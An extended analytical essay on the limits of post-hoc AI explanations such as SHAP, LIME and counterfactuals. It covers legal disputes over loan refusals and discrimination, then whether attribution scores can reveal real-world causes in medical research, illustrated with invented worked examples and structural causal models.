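A claimant often has to rely on an explanation from the party she is suing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast this with cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A lender that expects a challenge has no incentive to provide the most informative explanation, and it can choose from many by varying the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and even the model.

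Their experiments show how much freedom this gives. On German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals worked on another model that had made the same decision. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even when their predictions matched.

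Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for an output, so a court has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's. This is convincing for rankings of importance, since each method measures something different, but less convincing for a precise but-for question. If the court specifies the model, the record and the change, that question has exactly one answer, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input.

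*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that an explanation come with a card stating its mathematical guarantees, and works out examples for loan counterfactuals and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. Such a card could stop a lender from implying more than its explanation proves, but someone would still have to choose which explanation to issue.

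In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object that post-hoc explanations are "insincere by design". In their example, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacks one. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether it influenced the judge. If everyone granted parole that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have had equally good grounds for saying the prisoner was denied because he wasn't wearing one.

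The comparison misrepresents LIME, which reruns the model on altered inputs, so a T-shirt the model ignored would get a coefficient close to zero. The objection is stronger against LIME's straight-line approximation. In an invented law-school example, a line that fits the model well around an entrance-test score of 165 fits badly at 175. An applicant with a score of 175 who relied on that line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the model would require at least 3.4.

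Babic and Cohen also answer the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank that refuses an applicant needs to give only legitimate reasons that are consistent with the data, whether or not those reasons produced the refusal. They imagine a racist judge who gives every Black defendant a harsher sentence, citing a lack of remorse, but never applies this reason to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified by itself, and only a comparison across defendants exposes the discrimination. Courts tolerate this risk with human judges, but Babic and Cohen see no need to tolerate it with algorithms, because developers can choose a readable model. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen add that post-hoc methods are supposed to give the reasons that moved a decision but give, at most, reasons that would justify it.

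Hadfield's standard may be adequate for deciding whether a refusal was permissible, but it can't settle a dispute about causation.

### Running the model again as evidence

An expert can easily rerun a model with one fact changed to test whether that fact affected the decision. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first hearing. In Ana's case, the expert loads the version of the model that the lender used, enters her original record and checks that the model refuses her. The expert then replaces the false debts with the true figure and runs the model again. If the model now approves her, the false entry was a but-for cause of its output. This test doesn't require SHAP, LIME or the lender's account of its own system.

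This is the strongest reply to the critics, and Bordt and colleagues largely accept it. They advise that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. They do not settle which legally relevant properties such queries can establish.

The check on the original record matters because lenders retrain models and adjust approval thresholds. An expert who receives only the current version may be testing a system that never assessed Ana. With a language model, whose outputs vary between runs, the expert can report only how the change affects the refusal rate.

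The main obstacle to testing a system is getting access to it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that applicants should be able to test a limited number of inputs of their own choosing, and that the GDPR's right to an explanation arguably includes this. The Court of Justice did not extend the right that far in CK's case, so for now an expert working for a court or a supervisory authority is more likely to be able to run such tests than an applicant.

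Applicants may also not know what to test. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote propose giving them a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient would not think to mention. They acknowledge that this would remove much of counterfactuals' cost advantage.

### Whether the refusal was a mistake

Even a perfect account of why the model refused Ana doesn't show that it should have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues, who work at universities in Munich and Tübingen, examine what would show this. Suppose a lender's policy is to approve anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. They distinguish several kinds of error:

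- The refusal misjudges the outcome if Ana would in fact have repaid.
- It misjudges the evidence if people with her true features have more than an 80% chance of repaying.
- The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby if it misjudges the evidence for some record similar to hers.
- Its estimate of the chance of repaying is wrong somewhere nearby, perhaps without affecting any decision.

They prove that three common methods can establish only the last two kinds of error, even when the user combines them with correct intuitions about lending. The methods are counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which finds a few conditions that almost guarantee the same output for similar records. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved an applicant identical to Ana except for €10 more in income. If two such similar people should get the same decision, either Ana's rejection or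 the other applicant's approval is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some similar records, though every decision could still be right.

This result doesn't cover discrimination or other ethical grounds for calling a decision wrong, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If the law forbids a lender to consider ethnicity, a single counterfactual showing that Ana's ethnicity changed the output could reveal that the decision was wrong, whatever her chance of repaying. A nearby error can also justify a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and an explanation may do only the first.

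Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is a false entry whose correction reverses the decision, although their proof assumes that the model is right. Another is relevant information that the model never received, such as dated drafts from a student whom a school accuses of cheating with AI. The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains its model 20 times with different random settings, and 12 of the resulting models refuse Ana a loan while eight approve her. Twelve models are wrong if she should get the loan and eight are wrong if she shouldn't, so a model picked at random from the 20 had at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

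That figure shows that Ana's refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a person to look at her application again. It doesn't mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because it describes the choice of model before anyone knows its answer, and all the refusals may be right.

### Proving discrimination

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs with employers whose screening algorithm used a personality test. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit. Huang and Grote use it to show how much a true but-for statement can leave unproved. Even if Behm could prove that he would have got an interview with a better test result, he would still need to show that his disorder had caused the poor result, and that it had too little bearing on the work to justify rejecting him. Reports from earlier jobs supported him on the second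 point. An applicant with weaker reports might prove the same but-for statement and still lose.

Proxies raise a similar problem. If a model has no feature for ethnicity, an expert cannot change a refused applicant's ethnicity and run the model again. The expert can change her postcode, and if the model then approved her, that would prove the postcode affected the output. To show that the postcode stands in for ethnicity, the applicant would also need evidence about the ethnic makeup of different postcodes.

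When protected traits are among the inputs, testing them one at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but would offer her an interview if she were a white man. Ben's refusal has the same structure. With ten traits, each switched to one alternative, an expert would need to test 1,023 combinations.

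EU law also requires comparisons between groups. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether explanations of a model in use can meet the legal definitions of discrimination. According to El-Sharif's summary of the paper (2022), direct and indirect discrimination both require that members of a protected group receive less favourable treatment than others. Discrimination is direct if the criterion behind the treatment refers to the prohibited ground itself, and indirect if the criterion looks neutral but still disadvantages the group.

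Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. The rule excludes 40 of 100 applicants from an ethnic minority and 20 of 100 other applicants. Every refused applicant could receive the same accurate explanation, that they moved too recently. The disparity appears only when someone counts refusals by group. The lender could still try to defend the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but it would need evidence about repayment.

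Vale and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are useful but can't guarantee fair outcomes by themselves. El-Sharif gives two main reasons: the methods aren't designed to compare outcomes across groups, and they can be unstable or describe the model inaccurately. They therefore can't prove that discrimination is absent. The first reason would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation of a decision about one person doesn't compare groups.

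Group figures can't replace the individual test either. Huang and Grote point out that a model may discriminate against one person even if it performs similarly across groups, and that a model that harms a group doesn't necessarily harm every member. Some of the 40 minority applicants might have been refused anyway because of their debts. An expert would have to rerun each application without the residence rule to find out which of them lost a loan because of it.

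### The loan officer and the loss

If a loan officer makes the final decision, rerunning the model shows only what output the officer would have seen. Ana also has to prove that a different output would have led to a different decision. Records of earlier cases can help: if officers refused only five of the last 100 applicants whom the model approved, she has a strong argument, but if they refused 60, she has a weak one. The officer's notes on her own application might be more useful, because they could show that the officer had phoned her employer and refused her for another reason. Huang and Grote leave this complication out of their analysis, but they note that a person can misuse a good recommendation or compensate for a bad one.

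Ana must then prove her loss. If another bank lent her the same amount a week later on the same terms, she may have lost very little. If she lost a house she was trying to buy, she needs evidence that the seller would have waited for the loan and that the sale would have gone through. The lender's model contains no information about any of this.

### What a court would do with the expert

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether specialists accept it. The testimony must also fit the question in dispute, since a method may be valid for one purpose but not another.

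The requirement of fit is the main problem for attribution scores. An expert could calculate Ben's Shapley values correctly and still have no basis for testifying that his debts caused the refusal. An expert who replaced the false entry and reran the model would answer the but-for question directly, and the lender's expert could repeat the test. The lender could still dispute the model version, the replacement value, or the decision to change only one feature.

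Courts can also appoint their own expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case, so that neither party alone chooses the tests. The judge still has to weigh the expert's findings alongside the other evidence. In Ana's case, an expert could testify that the model would have approved her if her debts had been €5,000 instead of €40,000. The court would need her bank statements to establish that she really owed €5,000.

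## Whether explaining a model can explain the world

Bank statements could show what Ana really owed, but a doctor studying why some patients lose their memory, or a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease, has no such document to check. Some researchers therefore train a model on patients' records, calculate attribution scores and look for causes among the features with the highest scores. Whether this can work depends on what a scientific explanation has to contain.

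### What philosophers of science ask for

A bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example to distinguish explanation from description. Philosophers disagree about what a description needs in order to explain.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that we explain an event by deducing it from at least one law of nature and the particular circumstances. This is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). For example, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. But the same laws let us deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is so tall. The model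 also allows irrelevant facts into explanations. Men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, so under the model, a man's pills would explain why he isn't pregnant.

Many critics concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. On causal-mechanistic accounts, it must describe the parts and steps through which a cause produces its effect, such as the channels that open and close in a nerve cell's membrane when the cell fires. On interventionist accounts, it must show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. In James Woodward's version, C causes E if changing C from outside, in a way that can affect E only through C, would change E or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing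 how the drug works. Such a trial meets the interventionist requirement for an explanation but not the mechanistic one.

An attribution score supplies very little of this:

| Account | What it requires | What a score supplies about the model | What a score supplies about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A law and circumstances that imply the outcome | With complete methods, a sum that equals the output, but no law | Nothing |
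| Causal-mechanistic | The parts and steps that produce the outcome | Nothing, though research on a network's internals can supply them | Nothing |
| Interventionist | How the outcome would change if a cause changed | A dependable answer only for very simple models | Nothing without further evidence |

The flagpole example shows why the last column is so empty. Suppose a surveyor trains a model to estimate the heights of flagpoles from their shadows when the sun is at 45 degrees, so each pole is as tall as its shadow is long. If the average shadow is 6 metres long, a 10-metre shadow gets a SHAP score of +4 metres. That score describes the model exactly. But lengthening the shadow by holding a board above the pole would raise the model's estimate without changing the pole's height. Machine-learning models often infer causes from effects in this way, because effects such as symptoms and test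 results are good evidence of causes such as disease.

Some philosophers argue that a neural network meets Hempel's standard, because its weights act like a law and the input supplies the circumstances. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network's configuration is a law. Even if it were, the deduction would explain the model's output, not the patient's illness. An attribution score is therefore a descriptive explanation of how a model's inputs relate to its output, not a tested claim about causes in the world.

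The distinction is easy to keep in mind when the feature is absurd. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post about AI in health care, describes a model that correctly identified a brain scan as cancerous. An explanation tool called ReX, which finds parts of an image that are sufficient for the model's classification, highlighted the patient's eyeball. Nobody would infer that eyeballs cause brain tumours. The post's other example is more dangerous because the feature is plausible. A model warns that a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop. That may be true, but the explanation is not evidence for it, since the low blood pressure could have some other cause.

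### From a score to a treatment

*An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* describes a model that predicts mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability that sometimes precedes dementia. The system also takes a step from a score towards a treatment. Its data come from BIOCARD, a study that observed people without assigning them to treatments. The predictive features include walking speed, the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) and a protein in the spinal fluid.

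The paper states that its SHAP values measure prediction, not causation. For example, they don't show whether increasing someone's walking speed would change the outcome. But the system also has a module that maps features to interventions. Its list includes walking speed because people can change it, and the suggested ways to do so come from existing recommendations and guidelines. Those recommendations may rest on good evidence of their own, but the SHAP ranking adds a reason to target walking speed only if walking speed affects impairment, which the paper says SHAP values don't show.

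The full inference from score to treatment has four steps:

1. The model gives slow walkers a higher risk.
2. Slow walkers in the data develop impairment more often.
3. Slow walking contributes to impairment.
4. A programme that makes patients walk faster will prevent some cases.

SHAP supports only the first. The second can fail if the feature is a suppressor variable, though anyone with the data can check that by counting. The third is much harder to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that disease in the brain's small blood vessels slows people's walking and also damages their memory, while walking speed itself has no effect on memory:

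| | People | Slow walkers | Chance of impairment, whatever their walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vessel disease | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| Without vessel disease | 100 | 20 | 10% |

Of the 100 slow walkers, 34 develop impairment: 32 of the 80 with vessel disease and 2 of the 20 without it. Of the 100 fast walkers, 16 do: 8 with vessel disease and 8 without it. A model given only walking speed will correctly predict a risk of 34% for slow walkers and 16% for fast ones. The average risk is 25%, so slow walking gets a SHAP score of +9 percentage points. A clinic that took this for a causal effect would expect to prevent 18 cases by getting all 100 slow walkers up to speed, but it would prevent none.

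This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome. Reverse causation can produce the same figures. If the hidden condition is an early stage of the memory disorder, the disorder slows people's walking years before a doctor diagnoses it, and treating the slow walking treats only a symptom.

The fourth step can fail even if the third is sound, because the effect may depend on how people come to walk faster. The fourth step can also hold when the third fails. For example, an exercise programme might protect memory by improving circulation, with faster walking as a by-product. If the clinic credited the faster walking and replaced the exercise with better shoes, the benefit might disappear.

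*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, also warns against causal readings. It says that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* is less cautious. It says that interpretability can turn statistical predictions into "clinical insights", and illustrates this with a study of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which SHAP ranked the use of sedatives among the most influential predictors. Doctors often sedate patients who are on ventilators, so sedative use may only indicate which patients are sickest. A clinician who concluded that sedatives cause harm might withhold them from a patient who needs them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms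 to the Real World* says that people commonly misinterpret marginal SHAP scores as facts about real-world causes or statistical relationships.

### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use attribution scores in science often make a more modest claim. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, calls its SHAP readings "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". There is a good case for this use, because scientists get hypotheses from all sorts of weak evidence and experiments then rule out the bad ones. A model may pick up a combination of genes that conventional statistics would miss, and a false lead takes up some of a laboratory's time but doesn't harm a patient. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who reject most of explainable AI, accept that scores can hint at hypotheses.

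Schuster and Boge also defend it, saying that SHAP can sometimes identify potential causes that researchers can then confirm. They cite a 2021 study by Christian Feldmann and colleagues, who used explanations to find structural features of chemical compounds that act on two biological targets at once. Schuster and Boge don't describe an experiment that tested those features, so the example shows how a score can suggest a cause but not that the suggestion was right. But chemistry suits the method because a chemist can make a molecule with and without a given fragment and compare the two experimentally, whereas nobody can change a patient's age to test its effect.

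The value of a hypothesis generator depends on how often its suggestions succeed compared with those of a simpler method. A laboratory that can test only 20 genes could choose the 20 with the highest SHAP scores or the 20 that correlate most strongly with the disease. If suppressors take up several places on the SHAP list, the correlations may be the better guide. If the genes act only in combination, SHAP may find some that the correlations miss. Researchers could compare the two methods in a particular field by testing both lists and counting the successes. One success from the SHAP list would show that the method can work, but not that it works better than correlation.

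Existing knowledge can filter out some false leads before anyone runs an experiment. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* considers a model that has learned to associate eating carbohydrates with lower blood glucose because of a confounding factor such as exercise. SHAP would report the association accurately, and a doctor would immediately recognize that it contradicts physiology. The diabetes example from Martin and Haufe is just as easy to catch, for the same reason. But this check is weakest where a discovery would be most valuable, as with an unstudied gene, because nobody yet knows what effect to expect.

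Haufe and colleagues point out that a suppressor's relationship with the other features is stable, so explanations may highlight it repeatedly. A researcher may mistake this consistency for replication and adjust their theory to fit.

### The true causal model as the standard

The walking example needed a hidden cause, a count of who had it, and a rule for who became ill. A structural causal model writes such things down formally. Karimi uses the standard definition, which has four parts:

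- **V**, the variables that the model sets out to explain;
- **U**, background factors that come from outside the model;
- **F**, a set of equations, one for each variable in V, stating how its direct causes and background factors produce it;
- **P(U)**, the probabilities of the different values of the background factors.

For the patients above, the equations are:

vessel disease = U₁

walking speed = f(vessel disease, U₂)

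impairment = g(vessel disease, U₃)

Walking speed doesn't appear in the equation for impairment. That absence is the causal claim, and it lets a researcher answer each of Pearl's three kinds of query. An observational query asks how many fast walkers become impaired, and the answer is 16%. An interventional query asks what would happen if a clinic made everyone walk fast. Researchers write this with the symbol "do":

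P(impairment | walking speed = fast) = 16%

P(impairment | do(walking speed = fast)) = 25%

To calculate the second figure, the researcher replaces the equation for walking speed with "fast" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Half the people still have vessel disease, so the risk is 25%, the average of 40% and 10%. A counterfactual query concerns one person, such as a slow walker who became impaired. Answering it takes the same three steps as calculating the loan applicant's savings after a raise. With her walking speed set to "fast", she still becomes impaired.

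In a rival model without vessel disease, slow walking itself gives people a 34% risk of impairment and fast walking gives them a 16% risk. Both models match the recorded figures for walking speed and impairment perfectly, but only the rival predicts that the clinic's programme would lower the risk to 16%.

Karimi generalises this in *Position*, which divides the field's work into six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would differ for another input. One theorem states that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six. The proof shows that each question is an observational, interventional or counterfactual query of the kind just described. The other theorem states that the true model is necessary,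 because a model that differs from it in any equation, or in the probabilities of the background factors, will get at least one of the six wrong.

Both theorems follow largely from their definitions and assumptions. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts, so the true model unsurprisingly suffices. The necessity theorem assumes that the six questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of them, so a wrong model must answer at least one incorrectly. Karimi denies that this makes the result a tautology, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers almost never have but can still use as a standard. This comparison is a fair defence of the theorems as a definition of the goal.

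They don't show that someone with a single question needs the whole true model. A randomised trial can establish that a drug works while leaving most of the patient's biology unknown. Similarly, an engineer can find out how a lender's software treats debts without knowing what causes default. According to Karimi's proof, hidden confounders can distort what people infer from observed inputs and outputs, but an analyst can avoid this by setting a program's inputs directly. Elsewhere in the paper, Karimi treats such questions as being about a causal model of the software rather than of the world, which is the better reading. On that reading, the four-row loan table is a complete causal model of the lender's rule, although it contains nothing about why people fail to repay.

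### How often the assumptions hold

The sufficiency theorem assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop, that the background factors are well defined, and that there are no unmeasured confounders. Loops are common in medicine. For example, someone who walks less becomes weaker and so walks even less. Researchers can often handle this loop by treating each month's walking as a separate variable.

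Unmeasured confounders are the bigger obstacle. Karimi doesn't estimate how often studies avoid them, and an estimate would be hard to produce because researchers can't count the causes they failed to record. The assumption that there are none is safest inside a neural network, where researchers can see every connection, and in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment, so a hidden factor can't systematically affect both the treatment and the outcome. The assumption is less safe for hospital and lending records, which contain only some of the reasons doctors choose treatments and people borrow.

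Measuring the confounder doesn't always reveal the cause either. Suppose the researchers scan everyone's brain and record vessel disease. The records would fit the original account, in which vessel disease slows walking and damages memory, and fit equally well a chain in which a lack of brisk walking causes vessel disease, which then causes impairment. Under both accounts, walking speed and impairment are unrelated among people with the same vessel condition. The walking programme could work only if the chain is correct. Researchers would need an experiment, or good evidence about whether slow walking or vessel disease came first, to tell which account is correct.

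Causal discovery, the attempt to infer a causal diagram from data, usually assumes that two variables that look unrelated are causally unconnected, but two opposite effects may be cancelling out. It also needs large samples, and the search quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. Three variables allow 25 possible causal diagrams without loops, and ten allow more than four quintillion. Karimi accepts that researchers rarely have the true model and that simple correlational scores may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. For high-stakes decisions, Karimi would use an approximate causal model that draws on expert knowledge. This is reasonable if the approximation is accurate where it matters to the decision. But a researcher who left out vessel disease and drew an arrow from walking speed to impairment would still derive the false figure of 18 prevented cases, and the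 formal model would appear to support it.

### Three remedies

Karimi, Haufe and Afroogh agree that attribution scores don't explain the world. They were even co-authors of the paper that proposes expert verification, *Beyond Explainable AI*. But the remedies that they emphasise would lead the researchers behind a walking-speed model to do quite different things next:

| Remedy | What the researchers would do | What they could learn | Main obstacle |
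|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery (Karimi) | Infer a causal diagram and refine it with experts and interventions | Whether faster walking should lower the risk | Hidden causes, and rival diagrams that fit the same records |
| Formally defined problems (Haufe and colleagues) | Define exactly what the clinic wants to know, then test methods against that definition | Whether a method can answer the question from these data | Agreeing on a definition that matches what people need |
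| Expert verification (Afroogh and colleagues) | Check the predictions against later diagnoses and certify the model | Where clinicians can rely on its predictions | Accurate predictions don't reveal why people fall ill |

**Causal discovery.** Karimi wants researchers to look for suitable concepts first and then for the causal relations between them, since a perfect causal account of a million pixels would be no use to a doctor. Causes are also more useful in practice than correlations because, when circumstances change, often only one causal mechanism changes. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the equation that turns tissue into pixels changes but the disease does not, so an explanation based on the disease should still hold.

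*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries a version of this remedy. It infers a causal diagram from the data, estimates the strength of its arrows, and uses both to adjust the scores. In a health example where the researchers knew the true effects, it correctly gave mental health a score of zero, since mental health had no causal path to the outcome. It also gave substantial scores to sleep and diet, which affect body mass index. Kernel SHAP scored sleep and diet near zero, probably because the model could get the same information from body mass index directly. Ordinary scores can therefore miss real causes as well as suggest false ones. The paper also compares its method with five others on the insertion test, which adds features in order of importance and measures how well the model then predicts. This test can't show whether the inferred causes are real.

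Haufe and colleagues object that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They say LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so an important feature was simply whatever LIME highlighted. Under their proposal, researchers would first find out what users need to know and define that as a formal problem. They would then design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Only after that would they work on secondary qualities such as robustness.

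The walking example shows the benefit of defining the problem first. "Does walking speed matter?" could mean at least three things: whether it helps to predict impairment, whether it is associated with impairment, or whether changing it would prevent impairment. In the invented data, the answers are yes, yes and no. A clinic that had to choose one definition in advance would realise that it wanted the third, and that no attribution score could answer it. Defining the problem doesn't supply the missing evidence, but it can stop people from spending years on a method that can't produce it. Haufe and colleagues cite causal recourse as a precedent, because stating that problem formally led researchers to methods that need only partial causal knowledge. They also admit that no proof can show that a formal definition captures what a doctor or regulator meant, so people from different professions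 have to agree on it.

**Expert verification.** Afroogh and colleagues would have experts certify black-box AI systems instead of offering users explanations of them. They compare AI systems to paracetamol (acetaminophen). Clinical testing showed that the drug works, and people have taken it safely for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how. Patients rely on doctors and pharmacists to evaluate drugs, and they could rely on certified AI in the same way. The proposal includes standard tests for each field, expert panels, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and audit trails of its accuracy in use. Research on how models work internally would continue separately, for developers and scientists.

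A paracetamol trial differs importantly from a check of a model's predictions against later diagnoses, because the trial is an intervention. Some patients get the drug and others a placebo, so the trial shows that taking the drug relieves pain. The check can show that slow walkers are at higher risk, but not that any treatment would help them. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to give the AI system to randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients' health with that of patients at other clinics. That would show whether using the system helps, but not why anyone becomes ill.

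Verification also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the system. Afroogh and colleagues describe sepsis models that detected patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of the disease process. Such a model could pass every test at that hospital and fail at another, or at the same one after its procedures change.

### What accuracy leaves unanswered

Philosophers of medicine have argued about the same issue. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) set out the two positions in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. Alex London argues that medicine often succeeds by using validated associations without a robust causal account, and that demanding explanations could delay accurate systems that would benefit patients. Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, reply that accuracy alone can't justify trust. Boge and Mosig add that an explanation in medicine should meet scientific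 standards, meaning it should be testable and tied to a causal hypothesis.

London's argument is strongest when people need only the prediction. A clinic deciding whom to invite for a memory test can use an accurate model without knowing why slow walkers are at risk. The argument is weaker when someone has to choose a treatment. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly argue that an attribution score may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. A counterfactual about the model's output would not be enough, because the model would lower its risk estimate even for a patient who walked faster but stayed just as ill.

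A patient who hears that her risk of impairment is 34% will probably ask what she can do about it. If the model has been certified, she can be confident that about 34 in 100 people like her will become impaired, but she still won't know whether to take up brisk walking or have her blood vessels examined. A scientist trying to develop a drug needs to know what it should target, and the model's accuracy would be the same whether walking speed was a cause of impairment, a symptom of it or neither.
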